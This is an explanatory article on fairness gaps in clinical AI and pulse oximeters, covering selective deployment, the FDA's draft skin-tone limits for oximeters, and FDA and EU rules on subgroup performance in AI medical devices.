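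The same methods usually worked on artificial data that the researchers had built to contain a particular kind of bias. This is further evidence that developers should find out what caused a gap before trying to close it.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from pursuing the wrong kind of equality. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* ranks one method first on a set of skin images, even though it reduced balanced accuracy by 5.58%. The method ranked highly partly because it did well on statistical parity, a measure that rarely suits medicine.

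These results favour better training data over penalties for inequality, but researchers have mostly changed the training process. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, of which 66% changed how the model learned and 36% changed the data before training. Whichever method developers use, they should report each group's performance before and after applying it, because a gap can shrink when the worse-served group improves or when every group gets worse.

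### The care patients would get without the model

These studies compare one model with another, but a patient also needs to know how the model compares with the care they would otherwise get. The next table shows three hypothetical hospitals that are considering the 90/80 model and whose doctors detect different shares of cases without it.

| Cases that doctors catch without the model | Missed without it | Missed with it | Gap in sensitivity |
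|---|---|---|---|
| 85% in A, 60% in B | 15 in A, 80 in B | 10 in A, 40 in B | Narrows from 25 points to 10 |
| 75% in both groups | 25 in A, 50 in B | 10 in A, 40 in B | Widens from 0 to 10 |
| 82% in both groups | 18 in A, 36 in B | 10 in A, 40 in B | Widens from 0 to 10 |

If doctors catch 85% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, the model halves the share of cases missed in B, from 40% to 20%. Someone who compared the model only with perfect equality might reject it for its ten-point gap, leaving the hospital with the doctors' 25-point gap.

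Where doctors catch 75% of cases in both groups, the model improves detection in both groups but creates a gap between them. It fails both strict equality and the 85% floor. If the hospital enforced the floor by refusing to use the model in group B, it would miss ten more cases in the group the floor is meant to protect. A floor makes sense as a target, or when the hospital has an alternative that meets it. If it is used as a reason to refuse a model, it needs an exception for patients whose existing care is worse than the model.

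If doctors already catch 82% of cases in both groups, the model finds eight more cases than they do in A and four fewer in B. The model is acceptable under the fewest-errors rule because total missed cases fall from 54 to 50, but patients in B would be better off without it.

Hoche and colleagues' rule is that no correction may push a model below the standard of care. If the standard is the 82% that doctors achieve, the rule excludes the 80/80 model but allows the 84/82 model. The hospital has to apply the rule to each group separately. The 90/80 model catches 83% of all cases, so it would meet the standard on average but not for group B. Where several corrections meet the standard, Hoche and colleagues recommend the one that reduces performance the least, unless even a small loss would be dangerous for a vulnerable group.

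Existing care can also be too low a standard. If doctors catch only 60% of cases in B because the health service has neglected those patients, a model that catches 61% is an improvement but hardly fair. The hospital should therefore also compare the model with the best alternative it could reasonably obtain. The care-management algorithm was probably better for Black patients than no programme, but still unacceptable, because the developer could have removed most of its bias by changing the label.

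Roller and colleagues accept that a model that performs unequally across groups may still help patients if it carries clear warnings, especially where doctors have no other decision support. They want each model to come with a leaflet, like the one in a packet of medicine, giving its performance for each subgroup. They also warn that this disclosure must not replace improving the model. However, a hospital also needs to know how often its own doctors miss the disease in each group.

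### Using a model only for the groups it serves well

The hospital whose doctors catch 82% of cases in both groups could also use the 90/80 model for group A and leave group B to the doctors. It would then miss 46 cases in total, fewer than if it used any one of the three models for everyone, and neither group would do worse than before.

Vandersluis and Savulescu use the term "selective deployment" for releasing a model only for the groups it works for. The alternatives are to delay the model until it works for all groups, or to release it to everyone once it works for most.

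Vandersluis and Savulescu's simpler case is a University of Cambridge algorithm that predicts the course of breast cancer under different treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. Only about one in 100 breast cancer patients is a man, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that predictions based on women could mislead men. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend leaving men out because the algorithm helps many women and leaves men no worse off. Giving men unreliable predictions could have harmed them, and delaying the algorithm for women would have been levelling down.

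Melanoma is a harder case because the excluded patients belong to a group that has suffered injustice. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, an app that suggests what a skin condition might be, to people of all skin tones in Europe. Of the 16,530 samples Google used to train the underlying algorithm, 46 came from people with the darkest of six skin types, as did only one of the 4,146 samples used to check it. Google said it gathered more data before the launch, but there are no public figures on how the app performs in practice.

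Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss what Google should do if the app helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones. Releasing it to everyone would sacrifice dark-skinned patients for the benefit of others. Delaying it would harm light-skinned patients, who get melanoma about 30 times as often as dark-skinned patients, without directly benefiting dark-skinned patients. They favour selective deployment, provided the developer explains openly who is excluded and urgently collects the missing data. The excluded patients should also get easier and cheaper access to dermatologists.

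The argument holds only if the app does dark-skinned patients more harm than good. If it gave these patients more false alarms but also got more of them to a specialist in time, Vandersluis and Savulescu would release it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each skin tone. So a performance gap alone doesn't justify excluding anyone. In the hospital whose doctors catch 75% of cases, withholding the 90/80 model from B would be a mistake.

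Critics can object that selective deployment makes people who are already worse off wait again. The shortage of data may result from injustice, including poor access to care and mistrust after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that the same reasoning would make women wait for the breast cancer algorithm until men can have one. Critics might answer that men are not a disadvantaged group. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that breast cancer is more common in men of African descent than in white men, and that few people would deny women the algorithm for those men's sake. Following Parfit, they would give disadvantaged patients priority, but a large enough benefit to others could outweigh it.

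That reply is persuasive for rare conditions, where few patients are excluded and data are slow to collect. It is weaker for diseases such as diabetes, which Vandersluis and Savulescu themselves treat as a different case because it disproportionately affects darker-skinned people and researchers can readily collect data from them.

*Generalization*, a paper on AI in patient care, raises the concern that selective deployment could consistently exclude the same marginalised groups. It treats exclusions based on social categories as more concerning than those based on biology. Skin tone, unlike a patient's insurance, can affect how a melanoma looks in a photograph, for example.

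Selective deployment may also remove the incentive to fix the model. A company that can sell to 90% of patients has less reason to spend money on the other 10%, while delaying the release would maintain the incentive. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge this problem and want regulators to check that the exclusion has a sound scientific reason and that the developer carries out its plan to include everyone. A binding deadline would preserve some of the incentive without making other patients wait, but only if the regulator were willing to withdraw a popular product when the developer missed the deadline.

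For excluded patients to be no worse off, their own care must also stay the same. A hospital that closed its dermatology clinics because an app could handle most patients would harm those who could not use the app. Even if the clinics stayed open, assigning patients to a doctor or a machine by race could be degrading, as Grote and Keeling warned.

Finally, the hospital must be able to identify the patients it plans to exclude. The patients a model serves badly may share an unusual combination of traits that nobody has recorded. Software can try to detect patients who differ from the training data, or predictions that are especially uncertain, but Vandersluis and Savulescu cite evidence that such tools are often unreliable. If no workable method exists, they would delay deployment until the model works reasonably well for the patients it would otherwise harm.

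## The numerical limits the FDA proposed for pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It is a measuring device, not a prediction model. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a numerical limit on how much an oximeter's performance can differ between people with lighter and darker skin. Hospitals and developers have mostly avoided setting such limits for models.

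Clinical models and scoring systems also use oximeter readings, so any error in the readings carries over into their results. Doctors often use the readings to grade sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring detected about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones when researchers used airflow to define the events.

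### How skin pigment can distort a reading

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. The device uses the ratio of red to infrared absorption to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory can measure this percentage directly, but only in blood from an artery.

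Melanin, the main pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and it absorbs more red than infrared. Oximeters are designed to correct for this by using only the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat. The FDA's *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices*, a 2023 discussion paper, describes the hypothesis that melanin still changes the mix of light reaching the sensor enough to distort the result. Researchers don't fully understand the mechanism. Poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish can also affect readings.

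The dangerous error is a reading that is too high. A patient whose true saturation is 87% may get a reading of 93%, look safe, and go without oxygen. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the condition was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in white ones.

A later meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller difference. It pooled 15 studies covering 207,464 patients and found that Black patients were 67% more likely than white patients to have hidden low oxygen (confidence interval 47% to 90%). *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to the FDA from the consumer group Public Citizen, puts the absolute difference at 3.1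 to 3.5 percentage points. Together these figures imply rates of very roughly 5% in white patients and 8% in Black patients.

*Disparities in hypoxemia detection by pulse oximetry* found that patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed had 36% higher odds of death in intensive care and about three times the odds after surgery, though the surgical estimate was very imprecise. The false readings may not have caused the higher odds of death, since a patient with failing circulation is more likely both to get a false reading and to die.

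*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of those nine had 400 participants, but only one had dark skin, so the study had no real chance of detecting such an inaccuracy.

### What the draft asks manufacturers to show

Under guidance from 2013, which applies until the FDA finalises a replacement, a manufacturer tests an oximeter on at least ten people. At least two of them, or 15% if that is more, should have dark skin. The guidance sets no limit on how much the oximeter's accuracy can differ between skin tones.

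The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that would replace the agency's earlier guidance, recommends testing a device on at least 150 healthy adults. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls as low as 70%, while researchers compare the device's readings with the saturation measured in blood from an artery. Each volunteer supplies about 20 to 24 pairs of measurements, for a total of at least 3,000 pairs.

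Researchers match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and sort the volunteers into three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Each group should contain at least a quarter of the volunteers. At least half of the darkest group must also have very dark skin according to a colour-measuring instrument, so that a manufacturer can't fill that group with people who barely qualify.

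| What the manufacturer measures | Limit at 70–85% saturation | Limit above 85% saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error, all volunteers and saturations together | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Largest difference in mean error between any two skin-tone groups | Under 3.5 points | Under 1.5 points |
| Difference in mean error across 100 degrees of measured pigment | Under 3.5 points | Under 1.5 points |

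The FDA's term for meeting the last two criteria is "non-disparate performance".

Mean error is how far the readings are from the true saturation on average, counting readings that are too high as positive and those that are too low as negative. Overall error combines it with random error, which is how widely the readings scatter:

Overall error = √(mean error² + random error²)

This formula explains why the FDA wanted separate limits on the difference between groups. With a random error of 2.5 points, a device that is right on average has an overall error of 2.5. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, its overall error is 2.9, which is still under 3. A device could therefore pass the overall test while consistently reading too high for everyone with dark skin.

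Suppose that above 85% saturation a device reads 0.4 points too low in the lightest group, 0.1 too high in the middle group and 0.8 too high in the darkest. The largest difference between groups is 1.2 points, which is below the draft's limit of 1.5. But the whole 95% confidence interval for that difference also has to be below the limit, as in an equivalence test, so the device fails if the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.6.

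The manufacturer could repeat the study with more people. It would need roughly 270 volunteers instead of 150 to bring the top of the interval below 1.5, if the observed difference stayed the same. Taking more readings from the original 150 would help less, because the errors in one person's readings tend to be similar.

The last criterion uses pigment measured on the finger, where the sensor sits. An instrument records the skin's lightness (L*) and how yellow it is (b*), which together give the individual typology angle:

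Angle in degrees = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Very light skin scores 55 degrees or more and dark skin scores below −30. Researchers estimate how much the mean error changes across a span of 100 degrees, without sorting anyone into groups. Measuring skin colour in degrees is also a useful check on judgements made by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that another visual scale often classed people as darkly pigmented when an instrument did not.

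### What the limits would let through

The FDA had already proposed limits of 1.5 and 3.5 points in its 2023 discussion paper. It justified them by the "current limits of the pulse oximeter technology", which means it based them on what devices could achieve, not on how much error patients can safely tolerate. It applied the limits to the observed difference alone, in a study with as few as 24 people, so the device with a difference of 1.2 points would have passed.

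The looser limit at low saturation can be defended clinically, even though those patients are in the most danger, because an error there is less likely to change their treatment. If a patient's true saturation is 80% and the device reads 3.5 points too high, it shows 83.5%, and a doctor would still give oxygen. Near the threshold for giving oxygen, a smaller error could change the doctor's decision.

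NHS England supplied oximeters to people with COVID-19 at home and told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or below. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of these oximeter models on 903 intensive-care patients. At the same true saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1% to 27% of readings for light skin and 8% to 62% for dark skin, depending on the model. With every model, this error was at least 2.3 times as common for dark skin.

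A small shift in average readings can more than double the share of patients who get a reassuring result. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 92% and the device has a random error of 2 points. If the device is right on average in light skin, about 16% of patients with light skin will get a reading above 94%. If it reads 1.4 points higher in dark skin, which is just inside the FDA's limit, about 38% of patients with dark skin will.

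Martin and colleagues suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria, but their evidence has some weaknesses. They tested cheap home devices on critically ill patients, whose poor circulation may have exaggerated the effect of skin tone. Their light and dark patients were also 90 degrees apart in skin tone, not 100, so the worst model would have a gap of about 1.7 points on the FDA's scale and might fail. But the model with the smallest gap would be well within the limit, judged by its observed difference, and was still at least twice as likely to miss low oxygen in dark skin as in light skin.

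False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, as one would expect with a shared threshold. Using a different threshold for each skin tone would not fully solve the problem, because AUROC also tended to be lower for darker skin.

Mean error can make oximeters look more accurate for the group they serve worse. In EquiOx, a US study of critically ill patients, readings averaged 2.4 points too low in white patients and 1.5 points too low in Black patients, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, so by that measure the oximeters were more accurate for Black patients. But 20% of readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin, according to the American College of Cardiology (2025). The overall error was 3.9%, worse than in healthy volunteers, so a device that passes in the laboratory may perform worse on a ward.

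The criteria also permit some levelling down. A device that reads 1.8 points too high in everyone has no gap between skin tones, and with a random error of 2 points its overall error is 2.7%, so it could pass. A device that is accurate in light skin but reads 1.8 points too high in dark skin would fail, although it is more accurate for people with light skin and no less accurate for people with dark skin. The 3% ceiling on overall error limits how inaccurate a passing device can be.

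### A test of 34 oximeters

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is revising its oximeter standard, which regulators in many countries use. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes the 2025 draft as requiring at least 24 participants, including six from the three darkest skin shades and six from the lightest. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) compared the old and new approaches by testing 34 devices on groups of 24 or more healthy adults.

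| Criteria | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017 (overall error of 4% or less) | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 (overall error of 3% or less) | 22 |
| Anticipated ISO criteria, including a limit on the difference between skin tones | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria | 1 |

The last figure makes the FDA's limits look almost impossible to meet partly because the study used far fewer people than the draft recommends. A confidence interval from 24 people is about 2.5 times as wide as one from 150. If the interval extended 0.4 points either side of the estimate with 150 people, it would extend 1.0 points with 24, and a device could pass only if its observed difference were below 0.5. More devices passed when the researchers used larger groups. Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher in dark skin than in light skin across the whole range, so a demonstrated gap cannot explain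 most of the failures.

The researchers also simulated the results with different volunteers and found that eighteen devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the sample. This is a serious objection to small studies, because a manufacturer whose device failed with 24 people would be tempted to test it on another 24.

At least one device seems to have a gap far below the limit. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of that device, with over 10,000 data points, and found a difference of 0.28 points between dark and light skin at 70% to 80% saturation.

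### Objections from manufacturers and patient advocates

Manufacturers mostly objected to the size of the study. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that two trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called the figure of 150 arbitrary. They warned that testing laboratories lack the capacity for such large studies and that hospitals could run short of oximeters, especially for newborns. Both groups and the manufacturer Medtronic want the FDA to follow the ISO standard instead. AdvaMed added that makers of home devices might avoid FDA review by selling them as wellness products.

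MDMA also said that the FDA had based the minimum number of participants on a device with borderline performance. If so, the objection is reasonable, because a device with an observed difference of 0.2 could pass with 24 people even if its confidence interval extended a full point either way, while one with a difference of 1.2 needs a large study. The FDA could drop the fixed minimum but still require statistical confidence, so that only makers of borderline devices would have to recruit hundreds of volunteers. However, a group of 24 might include only six people with dark skin, and they may not represent others with dark skin.

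Patient advocates had different complaints. Abrams largely supported the new tests but objected to the proposed label, which would tell users that a device performs "comparably" across skin tones. Public Citizen wants the label to state the measured difference in performance between very light and very dark skin. The American Medical Association asked for explicit warnings on devices with known inaccuracies. It also complained that the draft lacked explicit benchmarks, even though the draft contains three numerical criteria.

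Public Citizen also wants the FDA to recall oximeters that perform poorly. In tests at the University of California, San Francisco, 13 of 33 oximeters failed the 2013 accuracy standard, but as of March 2025 the FDA had not recalled any oximeter for poor performance. Some researchers fear that stricter rules would raise prices. Abrams replies that the tested devices cost from $10 to $5,999 and that price had little to do with accuracy.

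A critique in Medical Brief calls it unfortunate that the draft does not require tests on patients. It acknowledges that such trials are hard to run, because patients with stable low oxygen levels are rare in well-resourced hospitals, and suggests making laboratory conditions more like clinical ones.

### Still a draft

The FDA still marks the document "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FDA publishes second-tier documents only if resources permit. Even a final version would be a recommendation, so manufacturers could propose another way to show that their devices are safe and effective.

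The delay also affects devices already in use. According to MedTech Dive, the draft asks manufacturers to test these devices for non-disparate performance too, and the FDA plans to list online the devices that carry the label. Meanwhile, companies choose which accuracy measures to advertise. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an overall error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That is a good result, but it does not rule out a gap between skin tones. A device with a random error of 1.4 points could achieve it while reading 1.5 points too high in the quarter of volunteers with the darkest skin.

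### Why a number was possible for oximeters

An oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, for which doctors accept arterial blood measurements as the reference standard. Because a laboratory measures saturation afresh for every comparison, the reference doesn't depend on how carefully past doctors recorded it in Black patients. By contrast, the care-management algorithm could have met a strict limit on the racial gap in predicting costs and still have overlooked sick Black patients.

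Researchers can also control volunteers' true oxygen levels. They lower every volunteer's oxygen through the same range, so they test the oximeter under similar conditions in all three skin-tone groups. Researchers can't induce sepsis in volunteers, so a sepsis model's performance gap between groups may partly reflect differences in how ill the patients were.

Zero mean error is the ideal for every group, and achieving it in light skin does not rule it out in dark skin. By contrast, the main fairness metrics for a risk model usually conflict when prevalence differs between groups, so a regulator that wanted to limit the gap in such a model would first have to choose a metric. The same choice arises for oximeters once a doctor acts on a cut-off such as 92%, because missed cases and false alarms then matter, and the FDA's proposed limits do not cover them directly.

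Practical conditions also make it easier to set a numerical limit for oximeters. An instrument can measure skin pigment, and there is a physical reason to expect pigment to affect readings, while race as hospitals record it is a much vaguer category. Oximeters all do roughly the same job, so one limit can apply to dozens of products. Data are also easy to collect, since 150 volunteers supply 3,000 comparisons. By contrast, data for a model that predicts a disease usually include only one outcome per patient, and few positive cases if the disease is rare.

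Some clinical models share many of these conditions. Kidney equations estimate a filtration rate that a laboratory can measure directly, so a regulator could limit the difference in their mean error between groups. A regulator could do the same for a model that estimates lung function from an X-ray, because patients can take a breathing test. But researchers couldn't set a volunteer's kidney or lung function to a chosen level, so they would have to compare patients who were about equally ill.

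For models that predict events such as sepsis, a workable limit would probably have to be narrower in scope. It could cap the difference in missed cases for one stated use, at one threshold and in a defined group of patients. The regulator should also base the limit on the harm those missed cases do. The FDA justified its oximeter limits by what existing technology could achieve. A limit set that way for prediction models would be lenient wherever developers had made little effort to close the gap.

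## How medical device rules judge gaps in AI software

The FDA has proposed no numerical limit on performance gaps in software that predicts or detects disease. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, according to MedTech Dive, and its reviewers judge each one on the evidence the manufacturer submits. The FDA described the evidence reviewers want in non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025.

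The legal test depends on how a device reaches the market. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A device with no predicate can go through a De Novo request, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Both of these routes require reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A 510(k) device is instead compared with its predicate, so a reviewer may find it hard to object to a performance gap that the predicate shares.

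### The evidence the FDA asks for

The FDA wants test patients to resemble the device's future users in demographics, disease severity and the equipment that produced their data. It suggests that it may be appropriate to test at three or more geographically diverse US sites, generally different from those that supplied the training data. Testing at different sites can reveal whether a model has learned the habits of one clinic. For example, if dermatologists at a clinic place a ruler beside moles that worry them, the model may learn to detect rulers, and a test at the same clinic would not expose the mistake.

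The manufacturer should also plan its subgroup analysis before the study begins. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, features of the disease, hospital site and equipment, and sometimes the user's skill. This makes it harder to report only the favorable comparisons.

The FDA is more lenient about sample sizes. A manufacturer needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result only if it makes a specific claim about the device's performance in that subgroup. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers". This creates an awkward incentive to avoid such claims, because a company that makes none can test few people in a subgroup and is then unlikely to find a gap.

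Some manufacturers will not know their test patients' race or ethnicity. The FDA's draft asks them to explain why the information is missing, why the evidence is good enough without it and how they have controlled the resulting risk. This is reasonable for old hospital records, which often lack such details. But the draft gives no example of an inadequate explanation, so much depends on how sceptical the reviewer is.

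Some software rejects poor-quality images before analysing the rest. The FDA warns that the rejected images may be the difficult ones, so a device with a stricter filter can look more accurate than it is. The agency recommends checking how many cases the filter removes and recalculating the results as if the model had got every removed case wrong.

The same check can reveal a gap between groups. Suppose an app detects 90% of skin cancers in the photographs it accepts, on both light and dark skin, but rejects 5% of the photographs of cancers on light skin and 20% of those on dark skin. If rejections count as misses, its sensitivity is 85.5% for light skin and 72% for dark skin. A manufacturer that excluded the rejected photographs would report no gap, though patients whose photographs are rejected may get another test.

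For software that advises a doctor, the FDA often cares more about the doctor's performance with the software than about the software alone. In a reader study, doctors interpret medical images with and without the device. Subgroup results from such a study would show whether doctors make up for a model's weakness in one group, as Grote and Keeling hoped, or make it worse. This emphasis on the "human-AI team" comes from principles that the FDA drew up in 2021 with the Canadian and British device regulators. The principles also call for representative data but set no numerical limit on performance gaps.

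### An example with no pass mark for subgroups

The FDA illustrates its advice with a hypothetical submission for software that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms. The manufacturer tests the software on 25,000 patients in five US health systems, 20% of whom have the disease. The manufacturer decides in advance that the 95% confidence interval must lie entirely at or above 75% for sensitivity and entirely at or above 50% for positive predictive value. The device meets both criteria, with a sensitivity of 84% (82.9% to 85%) and a positive predictive value of 55% (54.1% to 56.4%).

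The summary then gives results by race, age, hospital and type of electrocardiogram machine, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The FDA left the subgroup confidence intervals blank because the data are fictitious. The last column of the table below fills them in for race, assuming that 20% of each group has the disease.

| Group | Patients | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
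|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% | 79% to 88% |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 84.1% | 77% to 89% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% | 71% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

The observed gaps are small. Among 1,000 Black patients, the device would miss about five more cases than among 1,000 white patients. But the results don't rule out a sensitivity below 75% in the two smallest groups, so the device would fail the manufacturer's pass mark in both if the mark applied to each group separately. It would also narrowly fail at one of the five hospitals, where its positive predictive value was 51.4% and the confidence interval would extend down to about 49%.

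The overall sensitivity criterion offers little protection against a much larger gap. Black patients make up 13.6% of the study, so if the device caught 85% of cases in everyone else, it could catch only about 20% of cases in Black patients and still meet the criterion. An FDA reviewer who saw that result in a subgroup table would surely object, but would have to rely on judgement, because the device would have met every criterion set in advance.

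The comparison with the predicate also reports only overall sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for both devices, so a new device could beat its predicate on average and still do worse for one group. It lists the new device's sensitivity as 87%, a figure from the development data, although it was 84% in the independent test.

The example's model card, a short summary for users, warns that only 10% of patients were under 40 and that the device's performance in them may not be fully known. The test included 2,500 of these patients, yet the card gives no such warning about the 75 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, or about patients over 79, for whom the device's sensitivity was the lowest of any age group at 82.1%. The study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the statement of intended use does not, so a doctor would have to find the exclusion in the list of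 exclusion criteria. These are flaws in an illustration, but companies are likely to copy it.

### What can follow from a gap

When the FDA reviews a device, it treats a performance gap as a risk to patients. It writes that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that subgroup, and that this may affect which patients the device is for. If a manufacturer judges any risk unacceptable, it should reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Telling users about a significant clinical risk in some patients may not be "an adequate risk control" on its own. The FDA doesn't specify how large a gap must be before disclosure is insufficient.

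For the hospital model that catches 90% of cases in group A and 80% in group B, the decision might depend on the care available without the model. The FDA has published no such table, but each of these decisions would be consistent with its draft.

| Situation in group B | Decision that might follow |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone catch 60% of cases | Authorise the model for both groups and report the gap in the labelling |
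| Doctors alone catch 75%, and a second test is available | Authorise it with a warning not to rely on a negative result in B |
| Doctors alone catch 82%, and users can tell who belongs to B | Limit the intended use to group A |
| Doctors alone catch 82%, and users cannot tell who belongs to B | Refuse the model until the manufacturer improves it |

A narrower intended use protects patients only if doctors follow it. US doctors are generally allowed to use an authorised device on patients outside its intended use, and software built into a hospital's record system may score every patient automatically.

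Lin and colleagues found that most public summaries leave out subgroup results, so outsiders can rarely learn what gap the FDA accepted in a real device, or why. The draft may not fully solve this problem. It asks for subgroup performance in the labelling, but its list of contents for the public summary explicitly mentions only the demographic make-up of the data. The Disease X summary includes subgroup tables, so the FDA evidently considers them suitable for publication. It would help if the final guidance said so explicitly.

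### Gaps that appear after release

A device that worked equally well for two groups in testing may not do so later, for instance if a hospital buys new scanners or starts to serve different patients. The FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after release but generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. For a De Novo device, it may require monitoring for all devices of that type, and it may also make monitoring a condition of premarket approval for devices that need it.

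The draft suggests watching for changes in patient demographics and disease prevalence. Its list of what a monitoring plan may contain does not specifically include performance in each subgroup, which can get worse without changing the average much. In the Disease X example, software calculates performance every six months and sends an email if the result falls outside the expected range. If sensitivity in Black patients fell from 83% to 63% at a hospital with the same mix of patients as the study, overall sensitivity would fall by less than three points, which might not trigger the email.

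The FDA is still working out how to measure performance in ordinary use. In September 2025 it asked companies and others about their practical experience with methods, data sources and signs that a device needs reassessment, according to Mondaq. The final AI guidance may arrive sooner than the oximeter limits. Taylor reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalising the draft and writing separate draft guidance on generative AI.

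### Devices that use generative AI

A medical chatbot receives whatever a patient types or says, and its replies aren't limited to a fixed set, whereas a model that reads X-rays receives one kind of image and returns one of a few answers. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. The problem is worse for subgroups, since two patients with the same chest pain may describe it quite differently.

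In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and proposes no requirements, so it sets no limit on performance gaps. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

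The FDA discussion paper's main idea is to assess a device somewhat as doctors are assessed, with standard tests of competence, then checks in realistic conditions, then continued supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that the tests could cover, including subgroup performance. For subgroups, the FDA wants to test for differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy. The last three go beyond the usual sex, age and race, and they matter because a spoken assistant that misunderstands an accent could give bad advice to a patient whom an X-ray model would serve well.

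The choice of tests would depend on each device's purpose and risk. Manufacturers would set the pass marks in advance, but to prevent large performance gaps, the tests would need a pass mark for subgroups as well as one for the average.

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing its replies with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with what a median clinician would do. The panel is the better standard for a group that doctors already serve badly. If the median clinician tends to dismiss pain in Black patients, a device could match that clinician in every group and still dismiss Black patients' pain.

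Where real data are scarce, a manufacturer might add synthetic data, meaning artificial cases. This could help with small groups, but only if someone knows how real patients in those groups speak and what illnesses they have. Without that knowledge, a developer could generate hundreds of artificial patients and learn very little about real ones.

The most contentious question is whether regulators should allow more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among its key points. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a model on one set of patients, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted and costs a company less before it has any sales.

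That argument is persuasive for common failures but weaker for those that affect small groups. Suppose a device assesses 1,000 patients a month, 5% of them belong to a particular group, and one in ten of that group has the disease. The device would assess five ill patients from the group each month, so it would take 20 months to reach 100. If its sensitivity was ten points lower for the group, it would miss about ten extra cases among those 100. Staff would also have to find out which unflagged patients were ill, which records of the device's answers alone would not show.

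Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model that another company built. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file details with the agency, including subgroup test results. Device makers could rely on that file in their submissions, but they would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Because the file would be confidential, it could help a reviewer spot a gap but would not help the hospitals that buy the device.

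### The European duty to look for bias

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes looking for bias a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

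Article 10 covers more than the FDA's draft does, because the FDA considers safety and effectiveness and leaves discrimination to other agencies. The duty under Article 10 also depends on a gap's consequences. Twenty extra missed cases in group B would plainly affect health, while a gap in some harmless measurement might not count. But Article 10 sets no numerical threshold either, and "appropriate measures" could mean recruiting more patients from B, changing the label the model learns from, or restricting the model's use.

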